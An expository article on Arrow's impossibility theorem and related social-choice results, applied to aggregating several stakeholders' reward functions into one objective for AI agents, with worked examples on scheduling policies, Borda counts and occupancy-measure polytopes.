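# Arrow's and Sen's impossibility theorems and the choice of a shared objective for AI agents

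## What does it mean to choose one objective for several agents?

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common decision. Its best-known results are impossibility theorems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of conditions that each look modest on their own. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved a related impossibility for rules that let each person decide some private matter. Arrow and Sen were thinking of electorates and committees, but their proofs do not depend on the group being either.

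The same problem comes up when one AI system serves people who disagree, or when several AI agents with different objectives act in one environment. Standard reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a single numerical reward. If the parties would each choose a different reward, someone has to combine them into one. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, point out that control engineers already make such decisions when they automate access to road space, water or grid capacity, and mostly follow industry convention.

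### Policies and returns

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step of delay and as 0.81 after two.

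A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. Its return is the total discounted reward it earns on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward function, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works this out for a corridor of three cells. A robot tries to step left or right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $V$ be the expected return of "always step right" from the middle cell. The robot collects 1 with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it faces the same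 problem one step later, so $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives $V = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976$. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 from the left-hand cell. "Always step left" has a return of 0 from either cell.

The discount factor matters more when the reward is further away. If the discount factor drops to 0.5, the return from the middle falls only to 0.889, while the return from the left-hand cell falls to 0.395.

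A single reward function ranks all policies by their return, with ties possible, and the best policy is the one with the highest return.

### One system, many stakeholders

Now suppose that several parties care what the robot does. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) gives the setup that most of the later discussion needs. A stakeholder is anyone, human or AI agent, whose preferences are to count. All stakeholders share the same states, actions and transitions, but each stakeholder $i$ has a separate reward function $R_i$ and therefore a separate return $J_i(\pi)$ for each policy $\pi$. Stakeholder $i$ prefers policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ exactly when $J_i(\pi) > J_i(\pi')$, and is indifferent when the two returns are equal. For an AI agent, "prefers" refers only to this comparison of returns.

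A reward function is thus a compact way to specify a ranking of all policies. Writing the ranking out would be impractical even for a small problem, since three actions in each of ten states give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ policies, not counting those that randomise.

As an example, an AI scheduler runs one machine for three laboratories, stakeholders 1, 2 and 3. Every hour, each laboratory submits a job. The scheduler completes the first job in the queue, half-completes the second, and doesn't start the third. A completed job is worth 0.2 to the laboratory that submitted it, a half-completed job 0.1, and an untouched job 0. The operator has narrowed the choice to three policies, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each of which has a fixed queue order. The same situation recurs every hour, so the process has a single state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ sum to 10, so an hourly reward of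 0.2 gives a return of 2.

| Policy | Queue order | Return to 1 | Return to 2 | Return to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $y$ | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $z$ | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Stakeholder 1 ranks the policies $x, y, z$ from best to worst, stakeholder 2 ranks them $y, z, x$, and stakeholder 3 ranks them $z, x, y$. Every policy is one stakeholder's first choice, another's second and a third's last.

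### Order and strength

A profile lists each stakeholder's preferences. In the example, the three rankings form an ordinal profile, which records only order, and the three columns of returns form a cardinal profile, which also records strength of preference. If stakeholder 1's returns were 2, 1.9 and 0, the ranking would still be $x, y, z$, but that laboratory would hardly mind getting $y$ instead of $x$.

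The line between the two is less sharp than it looks, because policies can randomise. Consider a policy that tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows either $x$ or $z$ permanently. Its return to stakeholder 1 is $\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 1$, the same as the return from $y$, so stakeholder 1 is indifferent between $y$ and the coin toss. If $y$ were worth 1.9, stakeholder 1 would strictly prefer $y$ to the coin toss. Stakeholder 1 ranks $x$, $y$ and $z$ the same way in both cases, but we can tell the cases apart if we also know where the gambles fall in the ranking.

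*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that, for policies that answer a prompt in one step, a full ranking of randomised policies fixes a stakeholder's strength of preference except for the unit and the zero point. Suppose two utility functions, both linear in the policy's probabilities, put all randomised policies in the same order. Then the first is some increasing function $f$ of the second. Mixing two policies averages their utilities on both scales, so $f$ must turn averages into averages. The only increasing functions that do so are straight lines $f(t) = at + b$ with $a > 0$, where $a$ sets the unit and $b$ sets the zero point.

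When returns are added across stakeholders, the ranking of policies by total depends on the unit in which each stakeholder's rewards are measured. It does not depend on the zero point, because moving that for one stakeholder adds the same amount to every policy's total. In the table every policy has a total of 3. Doubling stakeholder 1's rewards, which amounts to measuring them in a unit half the size, changes that laboratory's returns to 4, 2 and 0. Its ranking of every policy, randomised ones included, stays the same, but the totals become 5 for $x$, 4 for $y$ and 3 for $z$, so $x$ is now the best. Alamdari and colleagues take this sensitivity as a reason to avoid summing rewards at all, since watching what an agent does can never reveal which unit is right. One could also conclude that the unit has to come from someone's judgement of how much one stakeholder gains compared with another.

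### What an aggregation rule delivers

An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective result to every admissible profile, not just the one in a particular dispute. Most of the difficulty comes from having to cover them all.

Hall and colleagues give the example of a grid that can't take all the power a group of solar producers could feed in, so the operator must cut some of them back. The operator could minimise the total cut, minimise the largest cut to any one producer, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of what each producer may still feed in. The last rule never shuts a producer out entirely. Each rule reflects a different view of what the group's objective should be, and Hall and colleagues note that engineers often propose such rules in the literature without arguing for them from general principles.

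A rule can return a ranking, a single alternative, or a reward function. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, follow the standard vocabulary, in which a social welfare functional returns a collective ranking and a social choice function returns one alternative. They prefer rankings because a social choice function needs an arbitrary tie-breaker when two alternatives are equally good, and it gives no information about the other alternatives, which would be useful if the winner became unavailable. But a system in operation runs one policy, so the mechanisms of Alamdari and colleagues return a single policy. Developers who fit a reward model to human feedback obtain a reward function to train on.

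A reward function ranks policies by their return, and the top-ranked policy is the one to run. Each step discards information, so the reward function carries the most. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two reward functions that order policies the same way always have the same optimal policies, but two with the same optimal policies may order the rest differently.

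A reward function can always be found that makes a given policy optimal, but not always one that matches a given ranking of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows both. If the policy is deterministic, it is enough to give a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. For rankings, the paper gives an example with two states and four deterministic policies, in which any reward function that gives three of the policies equal value also gives the fourth that value. A group could coherently rank three of those policies as tied and the fourth above them, but no ordinary reward function could express that ranking. So a rule that produces good rankings may not produce anything a learning algorithm can use.

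It also matters whether the group's members compare single actions or whole policies. Kulkarni and Neth study a planner whose actions change what the members will want later. They reject an earlier proposal by Parkes and Procaccia that such a planner should never take an action when every member currently prefers another. Suppose one action gives each member 1 now and nothing afterwards, and the other gives nothing now and 1 at every later step. Everyone prefers the first if they consider only the present step, but with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ the second is worth 9 to each of them. The conflict disappears if the members compare whole policies, because a policy's return includes the later steps.

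### Many acting agents, and the team reward

So far one system has done all the acting. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, several agents act at once. The next state depends on all their actions together, and each agent receives its own reward. A joint policy specifies a policy for every agent, and each agent's return depends on the whole of it. The vocabulary carries over if the acting agents count as stakeholders and the joint policies as alternatives. (Even one reward per agent can hide an earlier aggregation. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, call it a simplifying assumption, and give the case of a traffic-light controller that has to trade the flow of cars against fairness between queues.)

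Much of the research on cooperating agents assumes a team reward, so the aggregation problem does not arise. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a shared reward function as what makes a problem cooperative, and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a joint policy by its expected discounted team return. When all agents have the same reward function, the profile contains the same ranking for every agent, and a central controller that chose all their actions would face an ordinary Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán calls a shared reward the only reward structure in which "optimal" is unambiguous.

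The designer chooses the team reward before learning begins, and that choice settles how the agents' interests are aggregated. According to *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the field has traditionally understood cooperation as maximising the sum of all agents' utilities. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise describes the usual approach as either such a sum or one common reward signal. A designer who uses a sum has chosen addition over, say, the minimum, and has fixed the units, while one who starts with a single signal has decided directly what counts as success.

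Choosing one objective for several agents is harmless for a fleet of robots with one owner, but not in general, even where all parties receive the same outcome. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a group of friends who each send a software agent to settle on a holiday. The friends agree on what matters: cost, distance to the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums. They will all get the same holiday, and hence the same score on each criterion, but they still disagree because they weigh the criteria differently.

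### The best joint policy and the one that learners reach

Choosing a joint policy is a different problem from getting self-interested agents to follow it. The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Two agents each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so agents that each maximise their own reward both defect and get 1 each. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, so we can't predict what they will do from their agreement about which joint policy is better.

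Agents that share an objective can still fail to reach the best joint policy. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents always receive the same payoff. Each picks action 0, 1 or 2. Matching on 0 gives 10, matching on 1 gives 6, and matching on 2 gives 4. If one agent picks 0 and the other picks 1, the payoff is −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. The best joint policy is for both to pick 0. Early in training, though, each agent faces a partner that is still choosing at random, so action 0 averages −3.33, action 1 averages −4.67 and action 2 averages 1.33. Two agents that learn separately from these averages settle on action 2 and receive 4 instead of 10.

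Rădulescu and colleagues discuss mechanism design, in which the designer adds payments so that agents pursuing their own reward arrive at the outcome the designer wants. The designer must first choose that outcome, which requires an aggregation rule when the agents' rewards conflict.

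## What does Arrow's theorem say, and why is it true?

In the scheduler example, laboratory 1 ranks the policies $x, y, z$ from best to worst, laboratory 2 ranks them $y, z, x$, and laboratory 3 ranks them $z, x, y$. Suppose the operator compares the policies two at a time and lets the majority decide. Laboratories 1 and 3 prefer $x$ to $y$, so $x$ beats $y$. Laboratories 1 and 2 prefer $y$ to $z$, so $y$ beats $z$. But laboratories 2 and 3 prefer $z$ to $x$, so $z$ beats $x$. The majority preference forms a cycle, so whichever policy the scheduler runs, two of the three laboratories prefer the same alternative.

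The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called the Condorcet cycle, in 1785. The operator could get a winner by voting in rounds, but the winner would then depend on the order of the rounds. If $x$ meets $y$ first and the winner meets $z$, the result is $z$. If $y$ meets $z$ first, the result is $x$, and if $x$ meets $z$ first, it is $y$.

Arrow started with a set of properties and asked which voting methods could have them, whereas Condorcet and his successors had mostly studied the properties of particular methods.

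### The five conditions

Let there be a finite number $n$ of stakeholders and a fixed set of alternatives. Write $x \succsim_i y$ if stakeholder $i$ likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and $x \succ_i y$ if $i$ strictly prefers $x$. Each stakeholder's ranking is complete, meaning that it compares any two alternatives (possibly as a tie), and transitive, meaning that $x \succsim_i y$ and $y \succsim_i z$ imply $x \succsim_i z$. The same symbols without the subscript stand for the collective preference that the aggregation rule produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

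- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result for every list of $n$ complete and transitive rankings.
- Collective ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Pareto: if $x \succ_i y$ for every stakeholder $i$, then $x \succ y$.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every stakeholder compares $x$ and $y$ the same way in two profiles, the group also compares them the same way in both.
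- No dictator: there is no stakeholder $d$ such that, in every profile and for every pair, $x \succ_d y$ implies $x \succ y$.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more alternatives, no aggregation rule meets all five.

Three alternatives allow 13 rankings if we count ties, so three stakeholders can produce $13^3 = 2{,}197$ profiles. The rule has to cover all of them because the operator picks it before learning what anyone prefers. IIA links the rule's results for different profiles. Suppose the three laboratories changed their rankings to $y, x, z$; $z, x, y$; and $y, z, x$. The policy $y$ has moved in every ranking, but each laboratory still ranks $x$ against $z$ as it did before, so the group ranking of $x$ against $z$ must also stay the same.

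A "dictator" in Arrow's technical sense need not have any power. In the encyclopedia's example, a committee member called Zelig always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three, Zelig is always in the majority, so he meets the definition of a dictator under majority voting even though he only copies someone else. This can happen only because the profiles are limited to those in which Zelig agrees with somebody. Under an unrestricted domain, a dictator prevails even when everyone else wants the opposite.

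Arrow's first list of conditions, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), a year before his book, did not include Pareto. He instead required that an alternative never lose its place above another because stakeholders had come to like it more (positive association), and that no collective comparison be fixed regardless of what anyone prefers (non-imposition). Together with IIA, these imply Pareto. By non-imposition, the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$ in some profile. If $x$ then rises to the top of everyone's ranking, it stays above $y$ collectively by positive association. By IIA, the collective ranking therefore puts $x$ above $y$ in every profile where everyone prefers $x$ to $y$.

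The 1950 version also required a result only on a wide enough range of profiles, rather than on every profile as the modern version does. J. H. Blau later criticised and revised the theorem. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) agreed with the criticism but objected that Blau's revision required far stronger assumptions than Arrow's. Arrow restated the conditions in the 1963 second edition of his book, and the modern list is derived from those conditions.

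### Why a decisive group always shrinks to one

The usual proof is about which groups of stakeholders can determine the collective ranking when their members agree. A group is decisive for $x$ over $y$ if the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$ whenever all the group's members prefer $x$ to $y$, whatever everyone else prefers. A group is decisive if this holds for every pair. By Pareto, the group of all stakeholders is decisive. The proof has two steps, which *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls field expansion and group contraction.

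Field expansion is the claim that if a group $D$ gets $x$ ranked above $y$ in the hardest case, where all its members prefer $x$ to $y$ and everyone outside prefers $y$ to $x$, then $D$ is decisive for every pair. To prove it, take a third alternative $z$ and any profile in which all members of $D$ prefer $x$ to $z$, however the outsiders rank $x$ and $z$. Now move only $y$, so that the members of $D$ rank it between $x$ and $z$ and the outsiders rank it above both.

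1. The group ranks $x$ above $y$, because this is the hardest case that $D$ wins.
2. The group ranks $y$ above $z$, by Pareto, because everyone now prefers $y$ to $z$.
3. So the group ranks $x$ above $z$, by transitivity.
4. Nobody's comparison of $x$ with $z$ has changed, so by IIA the group also ranked $x$ above $z$ in the profile we started from.

So $D$ is decisive for $x$ over $z$. A mirror-image argument, in which the members of $D$ rank $z, x, y$ and the outsiders put $x$ below both others, shows that $D$ is decisive for $z$ over $y$. We can therefore replace either end of the pair with a new alternative. Repeating this takes us from "$x$ over $y$" to "$x$ over $z$", then "$y$ over $z$", then "$y$ over $x$", and to any other pair. Unrestricted domain allows us to rearrange the profile in these ways.

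For group contraction, suppose a decisive group has at least two members, and split it into two non-empty parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$. Consider this profile:

| Stakeholders | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| $D_1$ | $x, y, z$ |
| $D_2$ | $y, z, x$ |
| Everyone else | $z, x, y$ |

This is the Condorcet cycle with groups in place of individuals. If the decisive group consists of laboratories 1 and 2, the profile is exactly the scheduler's. Both parts of the decisive group prefer $y$ to $z$, so the collective ranking must put $y$ above $z$. Because the collective ranking is complete, it either puts $x$ at least as high as $y$ or puts $y$ above $x$. In the first case, $x$ is above $z$ by transitivity, although only $D_1$ prefers $x$ to $z$ and everyone else prefers the reverse. By IIA, the collective ranking puts $x$ above $z$ in every profile where $D_1$ prefers $x$ to $z$ and everyone else prefers $z$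 to $x$, so $D_1$ is decisive by field expansion. In the second case, only $D_2$ prefers $y$ to $x$, so $D_2$ is decisive by the same reasoning.

Every decisive group with two or more members therefore contains a smaller decisive group. Starting from the group of all stakeholders, we can keep choosing a smaller decisive group until, after finitely many steps, only one stakeholder is left. That stakeholder is decisive for every pair and so is a dictator. This violates the fifth condition, which proves the theorem. The argument works only if the number of stakeholders is finite. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows that the decisive groups form an ultrafilter, and an ultrafilter on a finite set always contains a set with just one member.

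Majority voting illustrates the proof. It makes laboratories 1 and 2 together decisive, and in the scheduler's profile it ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$. Transitivity would then require $x$ above $z$, but only laboratory 1 prefers $x$ to $z$, so majority voting ranks $z$ above $x$ and produces a cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) interprets the whole theorem as the result that any rule meeting the other four conditions must produce an intransitive collective preference for some profile.

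With two stakeholders, one profile shows the contradiction, and Arrow finished his 1950 proof this way. If the two disagreed about some pair and one of them prevailed, field expansion would make that stakeholder a dictator. So the group must be indifferent between any two options they disagree about. Let stakeholder 1 rank $x, y, z$ and stakeholder 2 rank $z, x, y$. Both prefer $x$ to $y$, so the group ranks $x$ above $y$. They disagree about $y$ and $z$, so the group ranks those two equally, which puts $x$ above $z$. But they also disagree about $x$ and $z$, so the group must rank those two equally as well.

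### Dropping one condition at a time

None of the five conditions is redundant. For each one there is a rule that breaks it and keeps the other four.

- Copying laboratory 1's ranking in every profile breaks only the ban on dictators.
- Using the fixed ranking $x, y, z$ whatever the stakeholders prefer breaks only Pareto. An operator who writes the objective without consulting anybody is following a rule of this kind.
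- Majority voting on pairs breaks only transitivity.
- Majority voting on a suitable limited set of profiles breaks only unrestricted domain. It works, for instance, if the number of stakeholders is odd and each wants a policy as close as possible to a personal ideal on one common scale. Whether preferences over an AI system's policies are limited in any such way is a separate matter, for the next section.
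- The Borda count breaks only IIA.

(With just two alternatives, majority voting meets all five conditions, since there is no third alternative to complete a cycle.)

The Borda count gives each alternative points for its position in each stakeholder's ranking, and the group ranks the alternatives by total points. With three alternatives, first place can earn 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Suppose that three of five stakeholders rank $A, B, C$ and the other two rank $B, C, A$. Then $A$ gets $3 \times 2 = 6$ points, $B$ gets $3 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 7$, and $C$ gets $2 \times 1 = 2$, so $B$ wins. If we remove $C$ and recount, with 1 point for first place and 0 for last, $A$ beats $B$ by 3 to 2.

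IIA is about changes in preferences, though, so a strict test keeps all three alternatives. If the two stakeholders who ranked $B, C, A$ switch to $B, A, C$, then $A$ has 8 points and $B$ has 7. Each of the five still ranks $A$ and $B$ in the same order as before, but the collective ranking of the two has reversed because two stakeholders moved $C$.

### Is a best policy enough?

Since a system runs only one policy, a complete collective ranking may look like more than anyone needs. If the operator chooses only once, from a set of policies that will never change, then this is right, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The choice from the full set can depend on the full profile, and the operator can simply run the Borda winner. (Stakeholders may still gain by misreporting their preferences, which is the subject of a different theorem.)

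But the winning policy may later become unavailable, as Kulkarni and Neth pointed out, and the operator then has to choose again from what is left. Arrow had this situation in mind in his 1950 paper, where the community ranks the alternatives once and then takes the highest one available on each occasion. So we should ask how much consistency between these choices is worth having.

*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) describes two requirements. Contraction consistency means that an alternative chosen from a set is still chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Expansion consistency means that an alternative chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two combined. Sen showed that, with finitely many alternatives, choices meet both requirements exactly when some pairwise preference could have generated them.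 An operator who wants to follow the majority on pairs cannot satisfy even contraction consistency. If the scheduler's choice from all three policies includes $x$, then its choice between $x$ and $z$ must also include $x$, although two of the three laboratories prefer $z$. The same problem arises if the choice from all three includes $y$ or $z$.

One could keep a collective preference but weaken the requirement that it be transitive. Arrow later defended transitivity because it makes the choice independent of the path taken to it. Charles Plott made this precise in 1973. If a group divides the alternatives into batches, chooses from each batch and then chooses among the winners, the way it divides them shouldn't affect the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires only strict preference to be transitive, while ties need not be. Some rules meet this weaker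 requirement along with all of Arrow's other conditions. One of them ranks $x$ above $y$ only if every stakeholder prefers $x$, and declares a tie when neither has unanimous support. In the scheduler's case, the stakeholders don't unanimously prefer any policy to another, so all three tie and the rule doesn't help the operator choose.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014) that every rule of this kind is what he calls a liberum veto oligarchy. A unique group of stakeholders, the oligarchs, decides any issue on which they all agree, and the collective result is a tie whenever they disagree. If there is only one oligarch, the rule is a dictatorship. If all three laboratories are oligarchs, we get the rule just described. If only laboratories 1 and 2 are oligarchs, $y$ ranks above $z$ and every other pair ties.

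The proof can still use field expansion, but not group contraction, which relied on combining a possible tie with a strict preference. Instead, we can show that the overlap of any two decisive groups is decisive. Let $D$ and $E$ be decisive groups. Let the stakeholders in both groups rank $x, y, z$, those only in $D$ rank $z, x, y$, those only in $E$ rank $y, z, x$, and everyone else rank $z, y, x$. Then $D$ ensures that the shared ranking puts $x$ above $y$, and $E$ ensures that it puts $y$ above $z$, so it puts $x$ above $z$. Only the stakeholders in both groups prefer $x$ to $z$, so by field expansion the overlap is decisive. The overlap can't be empty, because then everyone would prefer $z$ to $x$. It follows that there is a smallest decisive group, and that every other decisive group contains it.

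Each member of this smallest group has a veto. Suppose a member $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$ but the collective preference places $y$ above $x$. Let $i$ place $z$ between $x$ and $y$, and let everyone else place $z$ on top. Then $z$ is collectively above $y$ by Pareto, and $y$ is still above $x$, so $z$ is above $x$ even though $i$, and only $i$, prefers $x$ to $z$. By field expansion, everyone except $i$ would form a decisive group, which is impossible because every decisive group contains $i$.

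The operator could ask for even less: that strict collective preference never runs in a circle. This is just enough to ensure that any finite set contains a policy that no other policy beats, and it allows some rules without oligarchs. Suppose there are four stakeholders and three policies, and one policy beats another only if at least three stakeholders prefer it. A circle through all three policies would need nine votes, three for each link. A stakeholder with a consistent ranking can support at most two links, so the four stakeholders can supply at most eight votes. The rule has no oligarchs because no single stakeholder can block the other three.

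This escape fails when there are enough policies. Suppose that the rule also treats every pair of alternatives alike, and that extra support for an alternative never counts against it. Then if there are at least as many alternatives as stakeholders, someone has a veto. The scheduler's profile shows why for three stakeholders. Only laboratory 2 opposes $x$ over $y$, only laboratory 3 opposes $y$ over $z$, and only laboratory 1 opposes $z$ over $x$. If nobody had a veto, the lone opponent would lose each comparison, and the rule would again rank $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. The same argument works for $n$ stakeholders, with $n$ alternatives arranged in a longer circle. Even a small decision process can have tens of thousands of policies, so the result applies to a system that serves a few hundred people, as long as their rankings of the policies can vary freely.

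In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard questions the demand for a fixed collective preference. He traces Arrow's result chiefly to two requirements. Independence means that preferences about unavailable alternatives don't affect the choice. Fixity means that the same collective preference settles every choice, whatever alternatives are available. He holds that Arrow's own argument for independence undermines any rationale for fixity. An operator who agreed could run a new Borda count on whichever policies are available, ignoring preferences about the rest. The five stakeholders would then get $B$ when $A$, $B$ and $C$ are available, and $A$ when $C$ is not. But whoever draws up the list of candidates could influence the result, because adding $C$, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner from $A$ to $B$.

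### The argument over IIA

Arrow introduced IIA with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their rankings. He argued that the officials should strike the dead candidate's name from each list and work from the rest, since otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He illustrated the problem with a system that gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to each voter's first to fourth choices. Two voters rank $x, y, z, w$ and a third ranks $z, w, x, y$, so $x$ wins with 10 points against 8 for $z$. But if $y$ drops out and the officials recount with 3, 2 and 1 points, $x$ and $z$ tie at 7, even though all three voters prefer $x$ to $y$.

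The example doesn't quite support the condition, because the voters' preferences stay the same and only the list of candidates changes, whereas IIA compares different preferences over the same list. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions, though others have disputed this. In Gibbard's terms, officials who recount without $y$ satisfy independence because they ignore preferences about the dead candidate. Arrow's objection that the recount changes the result concerns fixity.

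In 1963 Arrow also defended IIA on the ground that nobody can observe preferences about alternatives that are not feasible. Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that IIA excludes much more than those preferences. In the American presidential election of 2000, IIA would keep the collective comparison of Gore and Bush from depending on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. But it would also rule out using their opinion of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as observable as anyone's. Arrow's argument from observation is weaker still for AI agents with known reward functions, since an operator who can model the process can calculate their return from any policy, even one that will never run.

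Arrow also defended the condition as a value judgement, which no theorem can settle. Suppose a distribution of bread and wine that everyone thinks fair gives the wine-lovers more wine and less bread, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because tastes for things nobody can have should carry no weight. Someone who thinks the wine-lovers deserve compensation for their loss will disagree.

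Critics sometimes blame IIA for the consequences of a stronger condition, strong neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all pairs of alternatives with the same pattern of preferences alike. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and the question is whether to move some money from Peter to Paul. Then suppose their fortunes are reversed and the question is the same. Peter opposes the transfer and Paul favours it in both cases, so a strongly neutral rule must give the same answer in both, which seems absurd. IIA doesn't require this, because it constrains each pair of alternatives separately and the two cases involve different pairs.

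Fairness conflicts with IIA, as Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2007. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is envy-free if neither would prefer the other's basket. If we move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann, Ann always prefers the new division and Bob always prefers the original, so IIA requires the group to rank the two divisions the same way in every profile. But with some tastes only the original division is envy-free, and with others only the new one is. To find out which, we need to know whether Ann or Bob would prefer to swap baskets, and IIA rules out using that information because the swapped division is an "irrelevant" alternative. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, which says the ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of them.

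Another objection to IIA is that it discards evidence about how strongly people feel. In the five-stakeholder example, the two who prefer $B$ to $A$ rank $C$ between them, while the three who prefer $A$ to $B$ rank nothing between them. The Borda count in effect treats the minority's preference as twice as strong. This is poor evidence, however, because it depends on which other alternatives are on the list. Suppose we add $C'$, a near-copy of $C$ that everyone ranks just below it, and score the places 3, 2, 1 and 0. $B$ now has 12 points and $A$ has 9, so the lead has grown from 1 point to 3 although nobody feels any differently about $A$ or $B$. A developer can easily generate near-copies of a policy, so IIA has a practical value here that it may lack in an election with a fixed list of candidates. If the strength of the minority's preference matters, their returns measure it better than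 the number of policies they rank between $B$ and $A$.

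## Does the theorem hold when the alternatives are policies?

Arrow's proof assumes that stakeholders can rank the alternatives in any order. Stakeholders who rank policies by return can't do this. For example, a coin toss between policies $x$ and $z$ has a return halfway between theirs, so no reward function can rank it above both. The proof moves one alternative in the rankings while holding the others in place, and this may require rankings that no reward functions produce. The theorem still holds for policies in almost every decision process, but showing this takes an extra argument.

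### Policies as points in a polytope

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. If we group the terms of the return by state and action instead of by time step, we get

$$J_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

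The sum is the dot product of two lists of numbers. One list depends only on the policy and the other only on the stakeholder.

As an example, take a machine with two modes, A and B. It starts in A, and at each step it can stay in its current mode or switch to the other. With $\gamma = 0.5$, three of its policies have these occupancy measures:

| Policy | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
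| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p$: always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $q$: switch to B, then stay | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $r$: always switch | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

A policy that stays in A but would switch out of B has the same occupancy measure as $p$, because it never reaches B. Every stakeholder is indifferent between the two policies whatever the rewards are, so we can treat them as one alternative.

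A list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure exactly when it satisfies one balance equation for each state:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_{\text{init}}(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a')$$

The left side is the total weight on state $s$, and the right side adds the weight from starting in $s$ to the weight from arriving there later. For policy $r$, the weight on A is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$. These conditions define a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but in any number of dimensions. In the example it is a triangle with corners $p$, $q$ and $r$.

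Alamdari and colleagues treat this polytope as the space of alternatives, since we can recover a policy from any point in it. In each state, the policy takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's weight. The point halfway between $p$ and $r$ has entries 1/2, 1/3, 0 and 1/6, so its policy stays in A with probability 3/5 on every visit and always switches out of B. This policy gives every stakeholder the same return as a coin toss between $p$ and $r$.

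A stakeholder's return rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same along a straight line through the polytope. A stakeholder can therefore rank three policies on one line in only three of the 13 possible ways. Either the middle policy comes second, with one of the two outer policies first, or all three tie.

### From one triple to all policies

If three policies do not lie on one line, each of the 13 rankings comes from some reward function. The steps from $x$ to $y$ and from $x$ to $z$ are then not parallel, so we can choose rewards that change the return by any amount along each step, independently of the other. In the two-mode machine, a reward of 2 for staying in B and 6 for switching out of B gives $p$, $q$ and $r$ returns of 0, 2 and 4.

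In *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, Le Breton and Weymark (2002) call three such alternatives a free triple. By IIA, the group's ranking of the triple depends only on how the stakeholders rank those three policies, and they can rank them in any way. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to the triple, and some stakeholder dictates the ranking within it.

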